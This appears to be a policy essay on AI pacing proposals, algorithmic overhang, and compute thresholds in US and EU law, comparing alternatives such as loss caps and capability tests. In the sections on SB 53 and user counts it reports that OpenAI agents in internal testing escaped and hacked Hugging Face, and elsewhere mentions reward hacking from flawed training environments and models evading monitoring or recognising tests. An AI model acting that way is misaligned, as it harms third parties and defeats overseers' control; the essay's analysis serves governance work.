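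OpenAI's recent history may be a closer parallel than any of these. If gw is right that its models' loss fell sharply in 2026 because it applied two years of research at once, that research was an algorithmic overhang, and OpenAI used it up within months. Measured ability did not jump to match, but this is only partly reassuring, because reinforcement learning had kept raising ability while loss was flat, and a general pause would stop those gains too.

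### Anthropic's delay and the proposed caps

By late 2026 the leading companies were discussing a slower pace more than a full stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He also announces that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

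A six-week delay creates very little overhang. Even at the faster growth rate in the worked example, effective compute rises by a third in that time, enough to lower loss by about 1.4%. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to alignment and related work. With fewer people looking for better training methods, algorithmic improvements should accumulate more slowly.

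A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suspects that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on their later training anyway. If so, the pause leaves no chips idle and creates almost no overhang, but it also slows Anthropic by less than six weeks.

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait between finishing a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable models. The wait deliberately creates a small capability overhang.

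Larger slowdowns would create more overhang. OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits to pretraining loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue that almost any way of slowing AI creates some overhang.

| Measure | What builds up | What could release it |
|---|---|---|
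| Cap on pretraining loss | Better pretraining methods | A company breaks the cap, developers relax it, or someone steals the methods |
| Cap on compute for capability research | Chips doing other work | Companies move the chips back |
| Delay before release or internal use | Finished models | Companies start using them |

Methods are probably the riskiest of these to store, because a rival outside the agreement can copy an idea far more easily than a data centre and would then benefit from the research without being bound by the limit. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer a loss cap that also restricted research on pretraining methods. A cap on research compute avoids some of this problem, because researchers with fewer chips for experiments will discover less. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting such research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence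 explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

### When an overhang makes a pause harmful

Larsen and colleagues' test is whether the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the time gained. A simple calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose developers pause for two years, then take c years to reach the level that steady progress would have reached in two. Count a year of safety research with today's models as 1 and a year with the stronger models that come next as v. Steady progress gives 2v of research before that level, and the pause gives 2 + cv. The pause does harm if

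v > 2 / (2 − c)

| Time to catch up after the pause | Total time to reach the level | The pause does harm if v is above |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2 years | 1 |
| 6 months | 2.5 years | 1.3 |
| 1 year | 3 years | 2 |
| 18 months | 3.5 years | 4 |
| 2 years | 4 years | No value |

With no catch-up, the pause gains two years. An 18-month catch-up reduces the gain, but the pause still helps unless safety research with stronger models is worth more than four times as much as research with weaker ones. When the catch-up happens overnight, the pause does harm if stronger models are even slightly better for safety research.

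Stronger models are probably better for safety research. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, and stronger models could also do much of the research themselves. Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, considers automating this research central to making AI safe. He lists overhangs among the ways that slowing down could backfire, but still wants society to build the ability to slow down, because some systems may need more safety work than a race allows. The overhang argument also assumes that people can study the stronger models safely. If those models might escape control, a year of working with them is worth much less, and the case for pausing before building them is stronger.

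The outcome therefore depends heavily on how a pause ends. A long cap that restricted only training runs, while chip production and research continued, could do net harm if a war or a change of government ended it overnight. If regulators instead raised the cap in small steps, with tests at each one, the main drawback would be that it gained less time than its length suggests. If they never lifted it, developers could use the overhang only by breaking the rules or stealing what others had accumulated.

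## Training-compute thresholds in law

Any rule that slows or supervises AI development has to define which training runs it covers. The 2023 pause letter covered systems more powerful than GPT-4, but nobody can measure a model's power before training it. The US federal government, the EU and several American states have instead used compute thresholds, which let a developer check whether a planned run is covered. The main laws set the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

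### Why legislators count operations

Before paying for any chips, a developer can use the rule of six to estimate whether a planned run will cross the threshold. Pistillo and colleagues count this among the main attractions of compute for regulators. They add that the figure is objective, that nobody can train a model without compute, and that outsiders can check the figure afterwards. An inspector who knows how many chips a company used, how fast they are and how long they ran can tell whether the declared total is plausible.

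Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities and most small companies. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of the top speed of an Nvidia H100, and rents for $2 an hour.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Rental cost | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 7 million | $14 million | 1 month |
| 10^26 | 69 million | $139 million | 9.5 months |
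| 10^27 | 694 million | $1.4 billion | 8 years |

The capability claim connects this number to danger. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from late 2024, explains the connection through what it calls anticipated risks, which come from abilities that no model has yet but some model may soon gain, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon. If such abilities appear first in the largest training runs, a regulator can find them early by testing only the largest models. Society then has some time to prepare before better methods give the same abilities to models trained with less compute.

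This argument does not require compute to rank every model correctly. It requires only that the first dangerous model be above the line.

### What each line triggers

| Law | Line | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the federal government about training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
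| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model | General-purpose model duties began August 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 and a training cost above $100 million | Write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, hire auditors and report incidents | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents; with revenue above $500 million, also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
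| New York's RAISE Act (amended March 2026) | 10^26, with revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Enacted |

President Biden's executive order came first, in October 2023. Its main compute threshold was about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, so it was aimed at future models. The order required companies to report information but did not let the government stop a release.

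Unlike the American thresholds, the EU's is a rebuttable presumption. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The developer can present evidence that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and can change the threshold without a new law.

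SB 53's definitions are harder to correct. California's Department of Technology must review them every year and send recommendations to legislators, but only legislators can change the definitions. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

SB 1047 would have given officials more power by letting a state agency set new thresholds by regulation from 2027. Its cost test also meant that coverage would have changed with the price of compute. The 10^26 run in the earlier table costs $139 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the bill would have covered it, but at $1.40 the same run costs $97 million and would have been exempt. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047 would also have put duties on auditors and on companies that provide computing power, while SB 53 and RAISE regulate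 only developers.

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he questioned whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations but substantially different duties. It requires developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risks but, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, does not prescribe particular standards for those disclosures.

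Legislators added the revenue test while SB 53 was in committee, to avoid burdening smaller startups. They set it at $100 million and later raised it to $500 million. A small company that crosses the compute threshold still has to publish a basic transparency report, but only large developers need a full safety framework. SB 53 became a model for other states, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as having enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

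The laws also count compute differently. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for later reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and other material changes. The EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, meaning text generated by another model.

These details can decide whether a law applies. Training the model in the earlier example, with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. If another model of the same size generated 6 trillion of those tokens, that took a further 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Including it brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, and the presumption applies.

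### A first filter or a poor proxy

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that compute was the most suitable available metric for finding general-purpose models that deserve a closer look, but a poor one for deciding what to do about them. They thought a developer whose model crosses the threshold should notify the regulator and test the model, and that the test results should then inform any precautions. They also wanted regulators to update the threshold and combine it with other measures as the technology changed.

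Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab Cohere For AI, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and keeps changing, so thresholds as governments had written them would probably fail to reduce risk. Better data, reasoning at the time of use and access to tools can all make a model more capable with little extra training compute.

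One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023 that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed within a year. By the rule of six, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Llama about 7 × 10^23, less than a fifth as much. A regulator who ranked the two by training compute would have ranked the weaker model higher.

The example is good evidence against using compute to compare models from different years, but it is weaker evidence against the first-filter argument. Llama 3 8B was far from the most capable model of its time, and larger models could probably already do anything dangerous that it could. To refute the first-filter argument, Hooker would need a model that was among the most capable in the world when it was released but was trained with less compute than the threshold.

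Training compute also doesn't measure a developer's safeguards. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek's latest models were below SB 53's compute threshold, although US government testing had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models. No compute threshold can detect this kind of risk, because a developer can add or remove safeguards with little change to the FLOP count.

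Transformer replies to critics of compute thresholds that only the largest companies could afford to test every new model for dangerous abilities, so a regulator needs a cheap way to decide which models to test. This argument is persuasive as long as crossing a threshold leads mainly to tests and reports. It would be much less persuasive if a regulator could keep a model off the market solely because of the number of operations used to train it.

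Legislators seem to have accepted that the compute threshold would miss some dangers. The California Legislature (2025) wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, which might require another law.

### A fixed line covers more models every year

As companies buy more compute, a threshold that once covered a handful of models will cover many. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning estimated how many by projecting growth in the total compute used for training and how companies would divide it between large and small models. They expected 103 to 306 models to have crossed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 to have crossed 10^26 (both 90% intervals). They also expected more models to cross each threshold every year than the year before.

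A threshold that rises with the largest training run avoids this growth. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that a law covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which is steady enough for a regulator to plan its staffing.

A compute threshold that rises with the largest training run can stop covering models that are still dangerous. Suppose the threshold is one tenth of the largest run so far, and that run used 10^27 FLOP. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP that can help someone build a biological weapon is covered, because the threshold is 10^26. When another company completes a run of 10^28 FLOP, the threshold rises to 10^27, and a new model with the same compute and the same dangerous ability is exempt. A moving threshold therefore works for finding new abilities but works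 badly for controlling abilities that have already appeared.

Algorithmic progress, by contrast, is a reason to lower the threshold, because it lets newer models reach the same abilities with less compute. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that a static 10^26 threshold will miss efficient new models while still catching older, wasteful ones. Raising the threshold over time would keep the number of covered models small, while lowering it would keep the same abilities covered. Both sides of the American dispute in late 2026 were responding to a real problem, but they wanted to move the threshold in opposite directions.

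### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which put them below the American threshold, and that some of these had advanced the frontier of AI capability, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He thought outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude needed, and he credited much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms. The disclosure is the strongest evidence so far against the threshold, and it provides the kind of examples that Hooker's argument lacked in 2024.

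The count also includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (backslashN, 2026). Anthropic therefore did not get below 10^26 simply by leaving out the stages that count under SB 53.

How much this weakens the case for the 10^26 threshold depends on which models were below it, and Anthropic did not name them. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, points out that "most" is not all, so the largest models could still be above the threshold. He guesses that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 used more than 10^26, while several earlier Opus models used less. If he is right, SB 53 still covers Anthropic's most capable models, and the threshold works better than it first appears. But several models that were near the frontier when they were released would still have been exempt.

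A company regulated under SB 53 can still have exempt models. The National Law Review explains that the law treats anyone who has trained or started training one model above the compute threshold as a frontier developer. However, the framework that the developer publishes applies to its frontier models. A company with one model at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and five at 8 × 10^25 has to publish a report on the first but not on the other five, even if customers mostly use those five for the same work.

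Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it had recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish thought regulators should also look at what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single training runs. In his view, compute remains an important input to AI research but is a less accurate measure of frontier progress than people had expected.

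Anthropic had an interest in publishing the figure, since it was already campaigning for the lower threshold, and outsiders cannot check the claim without figures for individual models. But companies usually keep training compute secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic would lose some competitive advantage by disclosing it. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believed Anthropic trained its models more efficiently, so more of them would fall between 10^25 and 10^26.

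Lowering the threshold would weaken one of the original arguments for counting compute. Transformer dismissed fears of secret training runs, arguing that few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. At the prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and takes 1,000 chips nine and a half months. More companies can afford that, and inspectors would have many more data centres to watch. backslashN draws a similar conclusion about international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters.

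### The hack that SB 53 did not cover

McCandlish also said that California's regulation did not cover the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents because it relied on the compute threshold alone. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. However, a reporting threshold need not be based on compute.

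The changes OpenAI requested suggest another cause. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company asked California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had been testing the two models internally when they escaped.

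SB 53's definition of a critical incident is also narrow. Most of the events it lists involve death, injury or the catastrophic harms the law is meant to prevent, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A break-in that exposed confidential data could fall outside that definition even if the model had been trained with 10^27 FLOP. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP might have helped, but it would not have been enough unless legislators also changed which incidents and stages of development the law covered.

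### The objection about smaller companies

A draft federal bill from Anthropic, circulating in Congress in October 2026, treated models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposed this lower threshold on behalf of smaller companies. In a 17 October post, quoted in part in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

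Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, putting leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He argued that the rule might protect the large laboratories it was meant to restrain, because they could absorb compliance costs more easily than their smaller rivals.

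His figure for the frontier and McCandlish's disclosure four days later can both be true. A few of the largest models may have used around 10^27 FLOP, as one outside estimate suggests for Mythos Preview, while other highly capable models used less than a tenth of that. But the disclosure gives weaker reason to infer that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, or a few times more, must be far behind the frontier. Training compute alone no longer shows which companies are the "true frontier" ones that Sacks would regulate.

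If the average developer had five models above the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, Kumar and Manning's forecast range for the end of 2028 would mean that the threshold covered roughly 20 to 60 developers worldwide. That is far short of most of Silicon Valley, but many more than the handful of companies Transformer had in mind. The number would keep growing after 2028, which gives some support to Sacks's "eventually".

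The burden depends on the duties imposed as well as the number covered. A fixed compliance cost of $2 million would be a fifth of revenue for a company that earns $10 million a year, but only 0.4% for one that earns $500 million. A revenue test like SB 53's therefore addresses much of the objection, and McCandlish described Anthropic's proposal as one for large developers. However, a well-funded laboratory with no products could train a very large model and still face only the lighter duties.

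TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that, under the draft bill, the government could block a model above the compute threshold only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This is close to what Heim and Koessler recommended, which was to use compute to choose which models to examine and a risk assessment to decide what to do about them.

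Other proposals would make more legal duties depend on who counts as a covered developer. Amodei wants federal law to require audits and outside evaluators working inside companies, and to set speed limits that prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended independent testing throughout development and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. Its baseline standards would apply to all AI companies, whatever their training compute.

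A badly placed compute threshold does limited harm if it only determines who must publish a report. It does much more harm if it exempts a dangerous model from outside testing or subjects a small company to the same audits as OpenAI. The evidence from 2026 supports a threshold closer to 10^25 operations for basic reporting and testing, with a revenue test for the expensive duties. It does not support using any fixed number of operations to decide which models are safe enough to release.

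## Identifying frontier models without counting training compute

A law can single out the most capable AI models without counting the operations that went into training them. It could look at what a model can do, how it compares with other models, how much money its developer has or how many people use it. A good trigger for legal duties would pass four tests:

- Timing: a developer can tell before training whether the rule will apply.
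- Cost: measuring takes little money and effort.
- Risk: models that meet the trigger are more dangerous than models that don't.
- Distortion: a developer can't easily change the measurement without changing the danger.

Timing matters because developers cannot carry out a duty before knowing that it applies. If a developer crosses the threshold only after releasing a model, a regulator can no longer make the developer filter the training data or guard the model against theft during training.

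Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. They responded with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which uses similar criteria: how early and how easily a quantity can be measured, and whether outsiders can check the result. The report also advises legislators to start from the purpose of the rule. A law meant to protect start-ups could exempt companies with few staff or little revenue. A law meant to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability should be based on test results for that ability.

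| Trigger | Known before training | Cheap to measure | Tracks risk | Hard to distort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Yes | Roughly | Fairly |
| Dangerous-capability tests | No | No | Most directly | Depends on who runs them |
| Rank among models | Only as a forecast | Yes | For new dangers | No |
| Revenue or research spending | Yes | Yes | Weakly | Fairly |
| Number of users | No | If the developer hosts the model | For widespread harm | Fairly |
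| Inference compute | No | Only with providers' records | Weakly | No |
| List of traits | Depends on the trait | Depends on the trait | If the list is right | Depends on the wording |
| Pretraining loss | As a forecast | With shared test text | For gains from pretraining | No |

### Testing for dangerous abilities

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a way to test whether a model would help someone carry out a biological attack. Novices attempt a simulation of the main steps with and without the model, and researchers measure how much the model raises their success rate. Some developers also publish safety frameworks that name in advance the abilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards.

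A trial like this is expensive to run well because it needs many volunteers. Suppose 20% of novices succeed without the model and 35% succeed with it. With 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 32 percentage points, so the model may have made no difference. With 200 in each group, the interval narrows to between 6 and 24 points, but testing one ability of one model then takes 400 volunteers.

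Before releasing o3, OpenAI (2025) tested it in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and concluded that it was below the company's own "High" threshold in all three areas. If a law attached burdensome duties to a company's own threshold, the company would have a reason to set the threshold high and test lightly. A tester who allows only one attempt can miss most of the danger if an attacker would make a hundred. Independent testers would have less reason to test lightly, but Bommasani and colleagues considered it an open question which tests were trustworthy enough to use in law.

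Standard benchmarks cost much less but go out of date. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on the multiple-choice test MMLU in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the test's questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating. A legal threshold of 85% would have identified GPT-4 when it was new. Two years later it would have covered many ordinary models, and there was almost no room to raise it enough to identify only the best.

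### Ranking models against each other

A trigger can compare a model with existing ones instead of using a fixed score. When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, they defined frontier models as large models that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Taken literally, this definition covers the first model to reach a new level of ability but not a rival's model that equals it a month later.

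A law could instead cover every model within, say, 10 points of the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the recent pace of 16.6 points a year, a leading model would fall out of that band after about seven months, and the regulator would lose authority over it even if it had dangerous abilities. Measurement error would also affect which models the law covered. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with a confidence interval from about 151.5 to 158.4, more than two-thirds as wide as the band.

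Developers would have trouble planning around such a rule. They can forecast their own model's score, but whether the rule applies also depends on what rivals release in the meantime. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, so how fast the threshold will rise is also hard to predict.

### Company size, users and inference

A company's accounts record its revenue and research spending before training begins, and auditors already check many of those accounts. But neither figure describes a particular model. Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic measures of company size because small organisations can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has shown. Even Anthropic and OpenAI may look small by headcount. The same measures would also cover huge companies in other industries that are only trying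 out AI.

A threshold based on AI research spending would identify frontier developers better than one based on revenue or headcount. It would exclude a bank with a small AI team but include a well-funded laboratory with no products, and it would cover models that a company uses only internally. Regulators would still have to decide how much of a shared data centre's cost counts as research spending, and an unusually efficient company could build a dangerous model while spending less than the threshold.

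The number of users indicates how widely a model's effects could spread. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission consider it, and treats 10,000 registered business users as a sign of wide reach. This measure is useful for harms that grow with adoption, such as errors in hiring, but poor for rare, severe harms that a single user could cause. Nobody can count users before release, when a model can already cause harm. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in internal testing. Even after release, developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, may never know how many people run them.

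Inference compute looks like a natural addition, since longer reasoning and repeated attempts can make up for less training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if a model answered in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it could reason at length or try many times. Ansari compared the EU's AI Act, Biden's revoked executive order and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none attached a duty to inference. California's SB 53, which the comparison leaves out, also counts compute from training and later changes to the model.

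A threshold on total inference compute would mostly measure a model's popularity. A model that uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token and processes a trillion tokens a day for its customers would use 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day and reach 10^26 in about 500 days, even if it were harmless. An attacker who makes a thousand attempts of a million tokens each would use 2 × 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of that daily total. To catch the attacker, a regulator would have to monitor individual users, which raises privacy problems that monitoring a training run does not.

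Ansari rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that major providers already used the technology behind fifteen of them. But the ratings assume a cooperative provider, and none of the twenty was adequate against a state that ran the model itself.

### Lists of forbidden traits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. With such a list, legislators can name the danger directly without estimating how much compute leads to it.

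If a law identifies models by a trait instead of by training compute, its wording must determine which models are covered. METR already credits AI with most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research, so legislators who wanted to ban AI that improves AI would have to say how much help is too much and how to measure it. Without such a limit, a trait can cover systems already in use, and the magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Setting a limit turns the trait into a capability test, and developers can't be sure of the result until they have trained the model.

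### Pachocki's proposal to limit loss

Pretraining loss is the most fully argued alternative to counting operations, because the chief scientists of two leading companies have debated it using their own data. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers set common limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit to staying within each limit until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and would then move on to the next limit. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

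*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal's main reason for basing the limit on loss. Pachocki believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of data, so a limit on loss would work however much of development AI had automated. He also expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested, which would make tests of their behaviour less reliable.

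A limit on loss, unlike a threshold on training compute, would still cover models trained with more efficient methods. If a company finds a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, a compute threshold could miss the new model. A METR employee quoted by thezvi considers loss much better than compute for this reason, since gains in compute efficiency seem to explain much of the acceleration in AI research. A developer can also forecast loss before a training run and measure it during the run, so it could stop before crossing a limit.

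Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged: comparison between laboratories, distance from tests that someone could act on, progress outside pretraining, and an unknown floor.

Comparing loss across companies' models is difficult partly because companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Measuring loss per character would solve this part of the problem. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared set of test text. That text would have to stay out of every company's training data.

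Regulators also can't learn from a model's loss which dangers to look for, so they would still need to test particular skills to decide what safeguards the model required.

The floor is the lowest loss that any model could reach, and nobody knows where it is. OpenAI's unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 on the company's own code. A model that reaches 0.70 has covered 24% of the distance from there to the floor if the floor is 0.60, but 76% if it is 0.69. A limit that looks cautious could therefore be close to the best that pretraining can achieve, and developers setting a series of limits would not know how many they needed.

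### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed shared measures for pacing and called loss an excellent research tool, but he argued against basing a limit on it alone. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his three reasons.

His first objection is that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. A falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 scored higher on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's account of o3 supports him. The company says it used about ten times more compute in both reinforcement learning and reasoning and still saw clear gains.

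Kaplan also thinks companies could game the measure with almost no downside by changing training in ways that worsen the reported loss but not the model. Larsen and colleagues agree that this is possible and would have technical auditors review the training methods and data and look for hidden ability. They expect auditors to catch flagrant cases. Others would be harder to judge, because a company can have ordinary research reasons for changing its training objective.

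His remaining objection is that limiting only pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. This training takes place in practice environments, each with tasks and a way of scoring them. If the scoring is flawed, the model can be rewarded for behaviour nobody wanted. Anthropic has thousands of these environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents.

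If Kaplan is right about this shift, a loss limit could do harm rather than merely fall short. Anthropic's evidence shows that bad environments can cause bad behaviour, but not that a model made equally capable through better pretraining would be safer, which the objection assumes. Companies might also respond to a limit by checking their environments more carefully, though competition gives them a reason to add new ones quickly.

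Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for developers to build a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. They still support the proposal because an agreed limit, even an incomplete one, could become the basis for wider limits. They want a reasonable third party to judge whether companies comply, but Pachocki did not name one.

Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly argues that AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor models deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. These quantities relate more directly to the danger than loss does. But nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it, and METR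 needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate the speed-up in research.

### How much a loss limit would slow progress

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast models improve when loss stays the same. The study used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. It adjusted loss for differences in tokens and fitted a straight-line formula:

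capability score = a + b × pretraining loss + c × release date

The constant c, the yearly gain at a fixed loss, was 6.9 points. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so the gain at a fixed loss was 52% of the total, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead of code.

At those rates, a 10-point gain that would normally take nine months would take about 17 months under a loss limit. Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the pace of progress if the result also holds for the leading closed models, but is far from certain that it does.

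"At most" is too strong even then, because the models in the study improved while their developers were also free to work on pretraining. Under a limit, companies would move people and chips into reinforcement learning, which could make progress at a fixed loss faster. But reinforcement learning may work less well without steadily better pretrained models to start from, and then a limit would slow progress by more than half.

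OpenAI's history is a reason to expect the faster outcome, at least for a while. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 came in eleven months at almost the same loss, a rate of about 24 points a year, which is faster than the usual pace of the frontier as a whole. Companies may not be able to repeat that gain, because large-scale reasoning training was new at the time, but a loss limit adopted in early 2024 would not have prevented it.

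### Combining several triggers

Bommasani and colleagues recommend against relying on one measure. Like Heim and Koessler, they would use training compute, if at all, only as a first filter. They find test results and evidence of a model's effects in use more promising for safety rules, once these can be measured reliably. They also want regulators to be able to replace a measure entirely, because adjusting its threshold does not help once it no longer tracks risk.

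The EU's AI Act comes closest to this design. Besides training compute, the Commission can consider a model's size, data, energy use, test results and number of users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to dangerous models that fall below every numerical threshold. This flexibility makes it easier to identify unusual models, but harder for a small developer to know in advance whether the law will apply.

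Regulators can impose duties in stages, as information becomes available. Before training, a developer knows its budget and planned compute, which is enough to decide who must notify a regulator and secure the model. After training, test results can determine which safeguards the model needs. After release, the number and type of users can show which models need closer monitoring. But combining triggers fails if a model must meet the first one before anyone runs the later tests.

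### One cheap and capable model

A hypothetical company has 60 employees, $40 million in revenue and $60 million a year to spend on AI research. It trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, for about $7 million at the rental prices used earlier. The model's pretraining loss is unremarkable, but after unusually effective reinforcement learning, the model scores within 5 points of the world's best model and can give a novice real help with a biological weapon. The company has not yet released it.

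This is an extreme case, but the training figures Anthropic disclosed for its 2026 models, which 凤凰网 reported, show that efficient models near the frontier already exist.

| Trigger | Does it cover the imagined model? |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP of training compute | No |
| Dangerous-capability test | Yes, if someone runs the test |
| Exceeds every existing model | No |
| Within 10 points of the best model | Yes, once someone measures its score |
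| $500 million in revenue | No |
| $1 billion in research spending | No |
| 10,000 business users | Not before release |
| 10^26 FLOP of inference | Not before release, and only if it becomes popular |
| List of traits | Only if the list includes help with weapons and someone tests for it |
| Limit on pretraining loss | No, since its loss stays above the limit |

When a small company trains a frontier model cheaply, only triggers based on ability cover the model before release, and they depend on someone testing it. The other rules don't require testing because the company is too small and the training run costs too little. A law could close part of this gap by requiring every developer of a general-purpose model to run a short, inexpensive set of benchmarks and, if the model scores near the frontier, full dangerous-capability tests before release. But the rule would apply only after training,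 when a thief could already have copied the model or an employee misused it.

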